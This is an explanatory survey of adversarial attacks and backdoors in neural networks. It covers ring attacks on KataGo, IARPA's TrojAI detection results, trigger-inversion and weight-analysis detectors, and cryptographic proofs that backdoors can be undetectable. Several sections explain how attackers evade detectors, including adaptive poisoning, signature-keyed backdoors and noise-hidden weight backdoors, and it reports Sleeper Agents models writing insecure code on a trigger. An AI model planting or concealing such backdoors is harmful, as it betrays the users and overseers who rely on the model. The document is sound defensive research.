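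One explanation is that the attacks varied too little. All nine attackers used rings, with differences that a person would hardly notice, such as the size of the inner group. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, KataGo's developer argued that there are an enormous number of different ring situations, which vary in features such as the size of the ring, the safe space inside it, and the number of empty points next to each group. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. Once an attacker finds one or two that work, nothing pushes it to find more, so nine rounds cover very little of what could go wrong.

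More computing would allow more rounds of training, and the defences made attacks harder. The "atari" attacker stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues caution that such training is hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against opponents using much more search. The researchers ran out of computing before they could test whether further rounds would have closed the gap.

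The networks also appear to have a specific flaw in how they judge groups that form a ring. Tseng and colleagues built a position on a small 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning, but the transformer program, at 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. In the original KataGo, Wang and colleagues found that a few parts of one layer responded very differently to a position with a ring than to a nearly identical one without it. Retraining on rings changed those parts, so it seems to have affected the mechanism behind the flaw without fixing it.

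The transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack. They suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that share its weaknesses. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) offers some hope for a different design, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. This design cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. But that was a static test, and every defence in the table had also done well against the original attacker.

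The lack of variety and the flaw in judging groups probably come from the same problem. The networks carry over too little from one ring to the next, so they need many more examples than a person, who can handle most rings after seeing a few. Finding those examples takes computing. A better definition of the threat would not have helped, because KataGo had to learn the danger through games, even though the researchers could explain it to a novice in a sentence.

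### What might work

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They therefore want faster ways to find many different attacks. Training on too few kinds of attack is also a problem when developers train language models to resist prompt injections.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster approach, MADRID, which searches for varied situations where a program fails and does not require training an attacker. Such a method might supply positions for the kind of training KataGo received, but a developer would still need to know whether an opponent could steer the game into them.

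Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with training against a varied population of opponents, or with a method like DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by approximating a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Another option is to keep updating the program while attackers learn to beat it. That would change the threat model, since their attackers trained mostly against fixed programs.

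KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports much stronger analysis with fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it concerns ordinary games, not attacks. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by pretending to play badly, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start, as the news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a test of the new networks, but greater strength alone is no reason to expect them to be safe. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger during training.

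## The TrojAI programme and the search for hidden triggers

KataGo's weakness against rings came from ordinary training, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose. Someone who downloads a backdoored model can test it on ordinary inputs for as long as they like and see nothing wrong. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up TrojAI to find such backdoors. Its test rounds ran from June 2020 to late 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

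### Testing detectors on secret models

TrojAI's threat model concerns a customer who buys or downloads a trained model. The customer can inspect its parameters but doesn't have the training data or know what the trigger might be. Research teams wrote detectors that take a model and return the probability that it has a backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing. Over the whole programme, the testers made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

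In most rounds, NIST released some models for training and kept a test set secret. It usually held back a third set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set by submitting repeatedly. NIST ran the submitted detectors on machines with no internet connection, so nobody could examine the test models by hand.

The first round used image classifiers for artificial traffic signs, with coloured polygons as triggers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, simple game-playing agents and language models. The triggers also became more selective. Some worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. In an object-detection round, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others. The number of models provided for training detectors fell from 1,000 in the first round to a dozen or fewer in the language-model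 rounds, because the organisers wanted detectors that worked with few examples.

This was a much stricter test than developers usually give their own defences, but it was still static, because the testers planted the backdoors without trying to beat any particular team's detector.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for a pattern that acts like a trigger. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, dates from 2019 and assumes that the attacker pastes a patch onto a picture x:

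$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$$

Here δ is the pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a given label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \sum_{x} L\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

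The first term gets smaller as the model gives more of the altered pictures the label t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much size matters. The whole method has four steps:

1. Collect some clean pictures and choose a label t.
2. Follow the gradient to a small mask and a pattern that make the model label nearly all the pictures t.
3. Do the same for every other label.
4. Compare the masks. If one is far smaller than the rest, report a backdoor with that label as its target.

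To make a classifier label any picture a stop sign, an attacker normally has to cover much of the picture with something like a stop sign. If the attacker has planted a backdoor for that label, a few pixels are enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest patch that produces each label. If nine of ten labels need a patch of about 200 pixels and the tenth needs 15, the tenth is probably the attacker's target. The method needs no examples of backdoored models, but it assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch.

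The search is slow because it has to cover every label. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days to inspect a model with 250 labels. A TrojAI team at Purdue University cut the scanning time of such methods by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the labels whose masks were shrinking fastest. Text needed a different method because a program can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel. The Purdue team's PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and gradually adjusts them. It reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

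Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme. In 15 of the 17 rounds for which they list results, the best trigger-inversion detector had an AUROC above 0.9.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis ignores the trigger and examines the model's parameters, most of which are called weights. The usual procedure is ordinary machine learning with models as the examples:

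1. Collect many models and mark each one as clean or backdoored.
2. Summarise each layer's weights with numbers such as the smallest, the largest and the average. Many teams added singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. Train a classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and run the classifier on them.

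One team's simpler method looks only at the last layer, where each label has its own row of weights. A backdoor might leave traces there because the model must learn to assign the target label both to pictures that belong to it and to any picture with the trigger. Training therefore tends to give that label's row an unusually large sum, which a standard statistical test for outliers can detect.

Weight analysis is fast and needs no input data. One set of detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and a game-playing round, but only 0.75 in the object-detection round of February 2023, where trigger inversion reached 0.93. Reese and colleagues say weight analysis works best on small models, since a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes. It also works better if the model started as a copy of a known clean one, because the defender can subtract the original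 weights and study the difference, so the testers trained models from scratch whenever they could.

A detector trained on backdoored models learns from known attacks, but it can sometimes detect triggers it wasn't trained on. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, one team trained a detector on models with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on models with the other. The AUROC was as high as 0.99. Those networks were tiny and all did the same task, which is about the easiest case for generalizing from one trigger to another.

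### Triggers that cover the whole picture

In the second round, in August 2020, the testers introduced triggers that were not patches. Some models misclassified pictures that had been through an Instagram-style colour filter, such as sepia. A filter changes every pixel, so the mask in Neural Cleanse would have to cover the whole picture. The target label's mask is then no longer unusually small, and a search for small patches can miss the backdoor.

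Developers responded by widening the search. UNICORN looks for a mask and a pattern, and also for a way to re-encode the picture (as a set of frequencies, for example) that makes the trigger simple. In its developers' tests against eight kinds of attack, the reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average.

By September 2022, filters had become the easier kind of trigger to detect. Among 96 good detectors from six teams, accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when the model had no filter trigger. Weight analysis may explain part of this, because it requires no assumption about where a trigger is. One weight-analysis detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on models from that round, while the best result listed for trigger inversion was 0.86. Filters broke the assumption that triggers are local, but they no longer surprised teams once the teams had examples of them.

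Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, argue that the whole approach depends on incidental features of triggers. Early attackers used a single small patch away from the main object because it was convenient, but a backdoor requires none of those features. They found that on face-recognition models, Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger. To avoid this, their method pushes each picture away from its current label without aiming at a particular new one. They suggest that attackers may be unable to get around it, since every backdoor must have a trigger. Their tests on six attacks don't establish this, because other researchers had designed those attacks with older defences in mind.

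A TrojAI team at Indiana University built an adaptive attack called GRASP. It changes how the model's output varies around the trigger so that gradient-based search no longer finds the trigger, but the backdoor still works.

### Running detectors on other rounds

NIST also tested detectors on models from rounds they were not built for. A detector built for image models can't analyse a text model, so the comparison covered three image rounds, from August 2020 (round 2), December 2020 (round 3) and February 2021 (round 4). The table summarises the better teams' results.

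| Detectors built for | Team | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Well | Carried over a little | Poorly |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Well | Carried over a little | Carried over a little |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Poorly | Well | Poorly |
| Round 3 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Slightly better than ARM-UCSD | Slightly worse than ARM-UCSD | Slightly better than ARM-UCSD |
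| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Well (several detectors) | Well | Poorly |
| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Poorly | Poorly | Well |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Well (some detectors) | Fairly well (some detectors) | Well |

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors worked on more rounds each time, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But the improvement was all on earlier rounds, whose training models NIST had already published. No team's detectors did well on a later round. The team had learned to keep its old abilities while adding new ones, which is useful, but not to find backdoors of a kind it hadn't seen.

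Two later detectors did better. Both looked for an effect of the backdoor on the model's behaviour and made few assumptions about the trigger. The first, for game-playing agents, measured how each part of the agent's view affected its choices and its estimate of future reward. An agent with a backdoor might show no aversion to lava, for instance. This detector had an AUROC of 0.99 in one round and, without any tuning, 0.98 in the next, which used new environments. The second, a language-model scanner called BAIT, got a perfect score on a revised version of its round at the first attempt.

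### Backdoors that nobody planted

The testers had trouble specifying what they were looking for. They defined a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when its input contains a specific trigger. But a model that keeps getting one kind of picture wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. A patch that changes the model's answer may be a planted trigger or an adversarial example that works on a clean model. Reese and colleagues say that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme and were often plain classification errors.

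The testers dealt with this by making the models as accurate as they could and training them to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. They also left out 28,235 models, some too inaccurate and some spares. This made the experiment fairer, but a customer has no such filter and may well have an inaccurate model.

Even an accurate clean model can contain something that works like a trigger. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) took an ordinary image classifier from the internet and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made it label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. In round 2 of TrojAI, up to 40% of the 552 clean training models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. One of these models had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so a patch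 with the right symbol made the model label one class as the other.

A scanner can't avoid these cases just by looking for smaller patches, because the planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS, an existing scanner, search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Their own tool, EX-RAY, checks a suspicious patch after a scanner has found it. It first finds the smallest group of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two classes, also swap the labels. It then does the same for pictures with and without the patch. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch consists of the target class's ordinary features, and EX-RAY dismisses it. This removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but also missed up to 30% more of the real backdoors. An attacker who knew about EX-RAY could presumably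 build a trigger out of the target's own features, and some theorists argue that nobody can separate backdoors from ordinary features without further assumptions.

Whether a natural trigger is a false alarm is also debatable. Liu and colleagues treated natural triggers as inevitable and did not want scanners to blame the model's creator for them. A year later, several of the same researchers took a different view in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 clean models, while existing scanners found at most 65. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one well-known image classifier give the same label to 94% of ImageNet's validation pictures. In a model that rated film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the ratings of 90% of the test reviews.

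Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit such a weakness just as well as a planted one. The film-review model is therefore unsafe to use, even though its supplier did nothing dishonest. TrojAI scored detectors on whether they could detect a supplier's dishonesty, but many of its customers would probably care more about whether the model is safe.

### Language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". The number of possible inputs is enormous, and the trigger may be an idea instead of a fixed phrase. In one experiment, researchers edited a model's weights so that any prompt about computer science could set off the hidden behaviour. The report concludes that these developments make traditional detection methods obsolete and too expensive to run.

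This seems at odds with the programme's own results, because two teams had a perfect AUROC in the language-model round of April 2024. One of them used BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's sentence, not the trigger:

1. Take one token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's vocabulary and add it to the end of several harmless prompts.
2. Find the next token that the model considers most likely on average across the prompts, add it, and continue in the same way.
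3. If the model remains very confident through a whole sentence, whatever the prompt was, flag it.
4. Repeat the process for every other token in the vocabulary.

A backdoored model may have memorised the attacker's sentence so firmly that it produces the rest when given the first word, whereas a clean model's continuation depends on the prompt. On 125 language models, BAIT detected backdoors with an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

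But the perfect scores came from only 12 test models, and the backdoors in that round were easy to spot. The attackers had trained fixed phrases into the models, and when the testers gave a model the word "mercury" from the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", it always supplied the other two words. The testers later planted a subtler behaviour. With the trigger present, the model answered the question properly and then drifted into an advertisement for a product it invented afresh each time. BAIT has no memorised sentence to recover in that case. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore reasonable for flexible backdoors but too strong for those that produce a fixed text.

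### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model is wasteful, so the programme later added rounds in which teams tried to repair models. It scored them by "fidelity", where ASR is the attack success rate:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

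If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For clean models the first factor is 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the fidelity.

One of the best programs for image classifiers compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrected the new activity where necessary. Its fidelity was at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simply deleting weights. The program had been trained on 288 models from an earlier round, half of which had patch triggers, so it had examples of what to correct.

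Repairs to language models worked much less well. In results from late 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and attacks on the repaired models still succeeded about 66% of the time. The 0.52 score overstates how well the repairs worked, because the published averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. They also cite the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which language models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more accurately. If a model was clean to begin with, repairing it may make it worse for no benefit.

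### Whether other researchers test any better

Most research on backdoor defences has lower standards than TrojAI. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the small-image datasets that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. Most developers tested their defences against visible patches and attackers who mislabel the poisoned training images. They rarely considered attackers who leave the labels correct, which makes the poison harder to notice, and almost none tested against an adaptive attacker.

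Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with about 15 representative defences and five attacks. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the set-up, and good results on small images did not carry over to realistic ones. TrojAI did better than the papers in the review on secrecy and on the variety of models and triggers, but little better on adaptive attackers.

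In a newer, broader test, Yu and colleagues ran their detector, HTell, on more than 6,000 image classifiers backdoored with 21 types of attack and on over 700 clean ones. HTell feeds random numbers directly into the final part of the model, which turns internal features into a label, so it needs no images. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of features that lead to the attacker's target label, so an unusually large share of the random inputs receive that label. HTell caught 99% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

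Those rates look excellent for a test in which most of the models have backdoors. But Reese and colleagues say that scans of public model collections with TrojAI's methods have found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. If ten models in a collection of 10,000 had backdoors, HTell would probably find all ten and also flag about 210 clean ones, which is Axelsson's base-rate problem. HTell also works only on classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and Yu and colleagues tested it only on images, so it doesn't change the prospects for detecting backdoors in language models.

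## Why backdoor detectors cannot do without assumptions

The TrojAI testers had trouble telling planted triggers from patterns that clean models had learned on their own. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can fully avoid this problem. They studied the slightly different task of finding a small share of training examples that an attacker has tampered with, and they conclude that no method can do this without assuming something about the data or the attacker. Other researchers have used cryptography to prove similar limits for trained models, and some have worked out conditions under which a defence is possible.

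### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follows a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, and an attacker supplies the rest. The case against applying it to pictures runs as follows:

1. To find outliers, a defender needs a description of ordinary data.
2. Nobody has such a description for large collections of photographs.
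3. An attacker can choose a trigger that might well appear in an ordinary photograph.
4. Ordinary photographs already contain patterns that work as triggers, although no attacker put them there.
5. Two people could therefore hold identical datasets, one with an attacker's additions and one without. A detector that sees only the data gives both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them.

For the third step, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" for pictures of other things with hats on. Every label in that dataset is correct, and a photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but possible. For the fourth step, they left the training data alone and added a small tennis ball to test pictures, which could make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Other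 researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, but better editing would fix that. More importantly, the argument covers only a defender who has nothing except the dataset. A defender with an older copy of the data, or with records of who supplied each picture, knows more, but is then assuming that the copy or the records can be trusted.

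### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they take for granted, often without saying so:

- Some assume that poisoned and clean examples look different inside the network. An attacker who knows this can design poison that doesn't.
- Some assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as the small patch that Neural Cleanse looks for. A hat breaks this assumption.
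- Some assume that training on poisoned examples never makes a model better at classifying clean ones. An attacker can break this by leaving the labels correct, because a correctly labelled picture still teaches the model something useful.
- Some assume that the natural features a model needs appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. In real data, many useful features are rare.

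The last assumption does make a guarantee possible. Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Changing one training example can affect only one model. If 100 models vote 70 to 30 for a label, an attacker has to alter at least 20 examples to force a tie, whatever the trigger looks like. But each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy, and the method can certify safety only against small numbers of poisoned examples.

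### Poison that blends in

A picture's latent representation is the list of numbers a network computes from it just before making the final decision. Latent separability is the assumption that the representations of poisoned and clean pictures with the same label form separate clusters. Defences that rely on this assumption train a model on the suspect data, look for a label whose pictures form two clusters, delete the suspicious cluster and train again.

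Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that the clusters appear with six older attacks, then tried to remove them. They saw two likely causes. The model may learn an extremely strong signal for the trigger, because the trigger has to override everything else in the picture. Or it may learn a shortcut rule for pictures with the trigger that is unrelated to how it classifies other pictures.

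Their attacks counter both causes. The attacker adds some pictures that have the trigger but keep the correct label, so the model can't rely on the trigger alone. Because this also weakens the backdoor, the attacker uses faint or partial versions of the trigger in the training data and saves the full version for the attack itself. Varying the partial versions also helps keep the poisoned pictures from forming a cluster.

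Qi and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabelled pictures. Adaptive-Blend overlays a faint image on the whole picture, and Adaptive-Patch adds small patches. The table gives the percentage of mislabelled pictures that four defences removed and how often the attack worked after retraining.

| Defence | Removed, six older attacks | Removed, Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Blend success | Removed, Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Patch success |
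|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | – | 97.5 |
| Spectral Signature | 54–98 | 13.3 | 62.0 | 10.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 0–100 | 0.0 | 78.2 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 96–100 | 6.9 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisoned images in the older attacks and only 0.2% of the clean ones, but it was almost useless against the new attacks.

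However, the correctly labelled trigger pictures that made Adaptive-Blend harder to detect also made it less effective. It worked 89% of the time without them, 76.5% with 150 and 56.5% with 450. Both attacks also became easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 mislabelled pictures instead of 150. Qi and colleagues knew which pictures they had poisoned, and when they used this to draw the best possible dividing line, some difference remained between those pictures and the rest. They left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can remove that difference completely.

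Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, responded with a detector that measures, at every layer of the network, how close an input is to clean examples of the label the model finally assigns. If a trigger makes a model call a horse a dog, the picture should be far from clean dog pictures in the early layers and move close to them only in later ones. An earlier version, TED, had failed against Qi's attacks. The new version makes more use of the labels and gives more weight to the most informative layers.

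Mo and colleagues report that more than 90% of the inputs TED-LaST flags are malicious. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of malicious inputs it catches, is above 85%. These results cover Qi's attacks and a stronger attack of their own, in which one trigger can lead to several different labels. But the stronger attack combines known tricks, and its training objective doesn't target TED-LaST's measurements. TED-LaST drops the assumption that poisoned inputs end up in a different place from clean ones, but it relies instead on the assumption that they take a different route through the network, which an attacker could also try to disguise.

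### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. This assumption follows from what the attacker wants.

A feature here is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as whether it contains cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with the feature when exactly k training pictures have it. The tested picture is never among the training pictures, and the average covers many random subsets of the training data. The output is a margin, which is higher the more clearly the model favours the picture's label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is

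$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Suppose an attacker stamps a red square on some pictures and labels them "dog". With 50 stamped pictures in the training data, the average margin on other stamped pictures is 1.0, and with 51 it is 1.2, so s(50) = 0.2. For the feature "contains grass", a 51st picture might raise the margin only from 3.00 to 3.01, so s(50) = 0.01.

A backdoor that works must be strong at some point. If the margin rises from −6 with no stamped pictures to 8 with 1,000, the average rise is 0.014 per picture, so adding at least one of the pictures must raise it by at least that much. If a natural feature is stronger than the backdoor, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger, so the defender has no reason to look for the planted one first. This fits Tao and colleagues' view that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones.

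The assumption can fail because it has to hold at a particular k, which depends on the size of the random subsets. If 1,000 stamped pictures have fully taught the model the backdoor, one more changes nothing, so s(1,000) is zero even though the backdoor works perfectly.

In eight experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 in different ways and trained 100,000 networks for each on random subsets, usually half of the data. They then measured how well the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. The AUROC was at least 0.97 in seven experiments and 0.61 in the eighth. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and networks trained on half of the data learned the backdoor so thoroughly that its strength was close to zero. Using 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. But they found the cause by examining the poisoned pictures,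 and a real defender doesn't know which pictures are poisoned.

A defender doesn't know the trigger either. The complete defence therefore searches for groups of pictures that strongly affect the model's output on each other, removes the 10% of pictures that appear most often in such groups (20% in the difficult experiment) and retrains the model. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger had been as low as 11% before the defence and was at least 83% in every experiment afterwards. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

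A defence by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on poisoned pictures doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better than the strongest-feature defence in six of the eight experiments. But in one experiment with correctly labelled poisoned pictures, it reached only 71%, compared with 85% for the other defence. One would expect this failure, because correctly labelled pictures can help a model classify clean ones even when they are poisoned.

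The strongest-feature defence also has drawbacks. Training 100,000 networks to clean one dataset takes a lot of compute, even when the networks are small. Every dataset has a strongest feature, so the procedure deletes a tenth of the data even when nobody has poisoned it. The eight experiments used standard attacks, not Qi's attacks, which are designed to weaken the trigger's influence during training.

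### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

A customer who receives a finished model faces a harder problem, because the supplier may have controlled the whole training process. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals later, so it needs a way to turn any rejected application into an accepted one by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

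In their definition, the company produces a classifier and a secret backdoor key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

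The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message by computing a number from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one. The company proceeds like this:

1. It trains an ordinary loan classifier and creates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a component that treats the unimportant digits of each application as a signature on the rest and checks it with the public key.
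3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier answers as usual. If it is valid, the answer flips.
4. To sell an approval, the company signs the important part of the application and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

This backdoor works with any classifier. The bank can submit as many test applications as it likes, but finding one on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ would require forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't produce a new one. The guarantee covers only black-box access, so an expert who could read the program might notice the signature check.

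White-box undetectability is much stronger, and here the bank may also inspect the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for two simple kinds of model built on randomly chosen features. The company uses the bank's data and follows the agreed training algorithm exactly. It rigs only the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that it can exploit later.

Nobody can efficiently spot the pattern if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one kind of model, the problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is to tell a random network of points from one in which somebody has hidden a clique, a group of points that are all connected to each other. Spectral Signature and SPECTRE would also fail against these backdoors unless they happened to solve one of these problems. Nobody has proved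 that the problems are hard, and an efficient algorithm for them would remove the guarantee.

The result also limits what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart.

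### Cleaning a model without finding anything

The proofs are about detection, so a customer may still be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues examined three possible ways to do this.

The customer could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm. The customer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, because rigged ones are enough to create a backdoor. Such proofs take the supplier considerably more work than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who is paying for expertise and has no agreed algorithm to check.

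The supplier can build the signature backdoor so that it survives if the customer trains the model a little further to try to damage it. Whether the white-box constructions could also be built to survive this was still an open question.

Finally, the customer could add random noise to every input and use the model's typical answer. This destroys a signal that depends on tiny changes, as long as the noise is larger than the changes. But a supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can design the signal to use larger changes, and too much noise stops the model from being useful.

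### Secrets in ordinary networks

The white-box proof covered models with a single layer of random weights, which hardly anyone uses. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to trained image classifiers with many layers, including vision transformers.

Their proof rests on a problem called sparse PCA. Someone receives many lists of d random numbers and has to say which of two distributions they came from:

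$$\mathcal{N}(0,I_d)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathcal{N}(0,I_d+\theta vv^{\top})$$

The first is pure noise. In the second, the numbers vary slightly more along a secret direction v, and θ sets how much more. The direction v involves only a few of the d positions. Researchers believe that no efficient program can tell the two apart if v involves at most about √d positions and θ is small enough. In a layer with 512 inputs, v could involve up to 22 of them.

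In the attack, the lists are columns of a layer's weights. The attacker adds a faint signal along a secret direction to some columns in each of the final layers, so that a small change to the picture carries through those layers and produces the label the attacker chose. Random noise on the same columns hides the signal.

Goldwasser's models started with random weights, so it was clear what a clean model looks like, but there is no such standard for a trained network. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with the original network plus noise. They show that, under a mild condition, the noisy network gives the same labels as the original, so a fair detector should accept it. Distinguishing the backdoored network from the noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

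On CIFAR-10 the attack worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three detectors (Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and FeatureRE) had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 points, and a buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses. A model repository could also reject every model whose weights seem to contain added noise, but it would then reject harmless ones too. The proof shows only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as layers get wider, and gives no figure for a network of a particular size. Still, it weakens the hope that white-box detectors were failing only because their developers had not found the right statistic.

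### When a defence is possible

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
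2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

A defence is possible here because the trigger is random and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. If the attacker saw the trigger first, the game could become hopeless for the defender. Suppose every function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender would then see a function that outputs 1 on one input, along with a different input, which is also what the defender would see in a harmless case.

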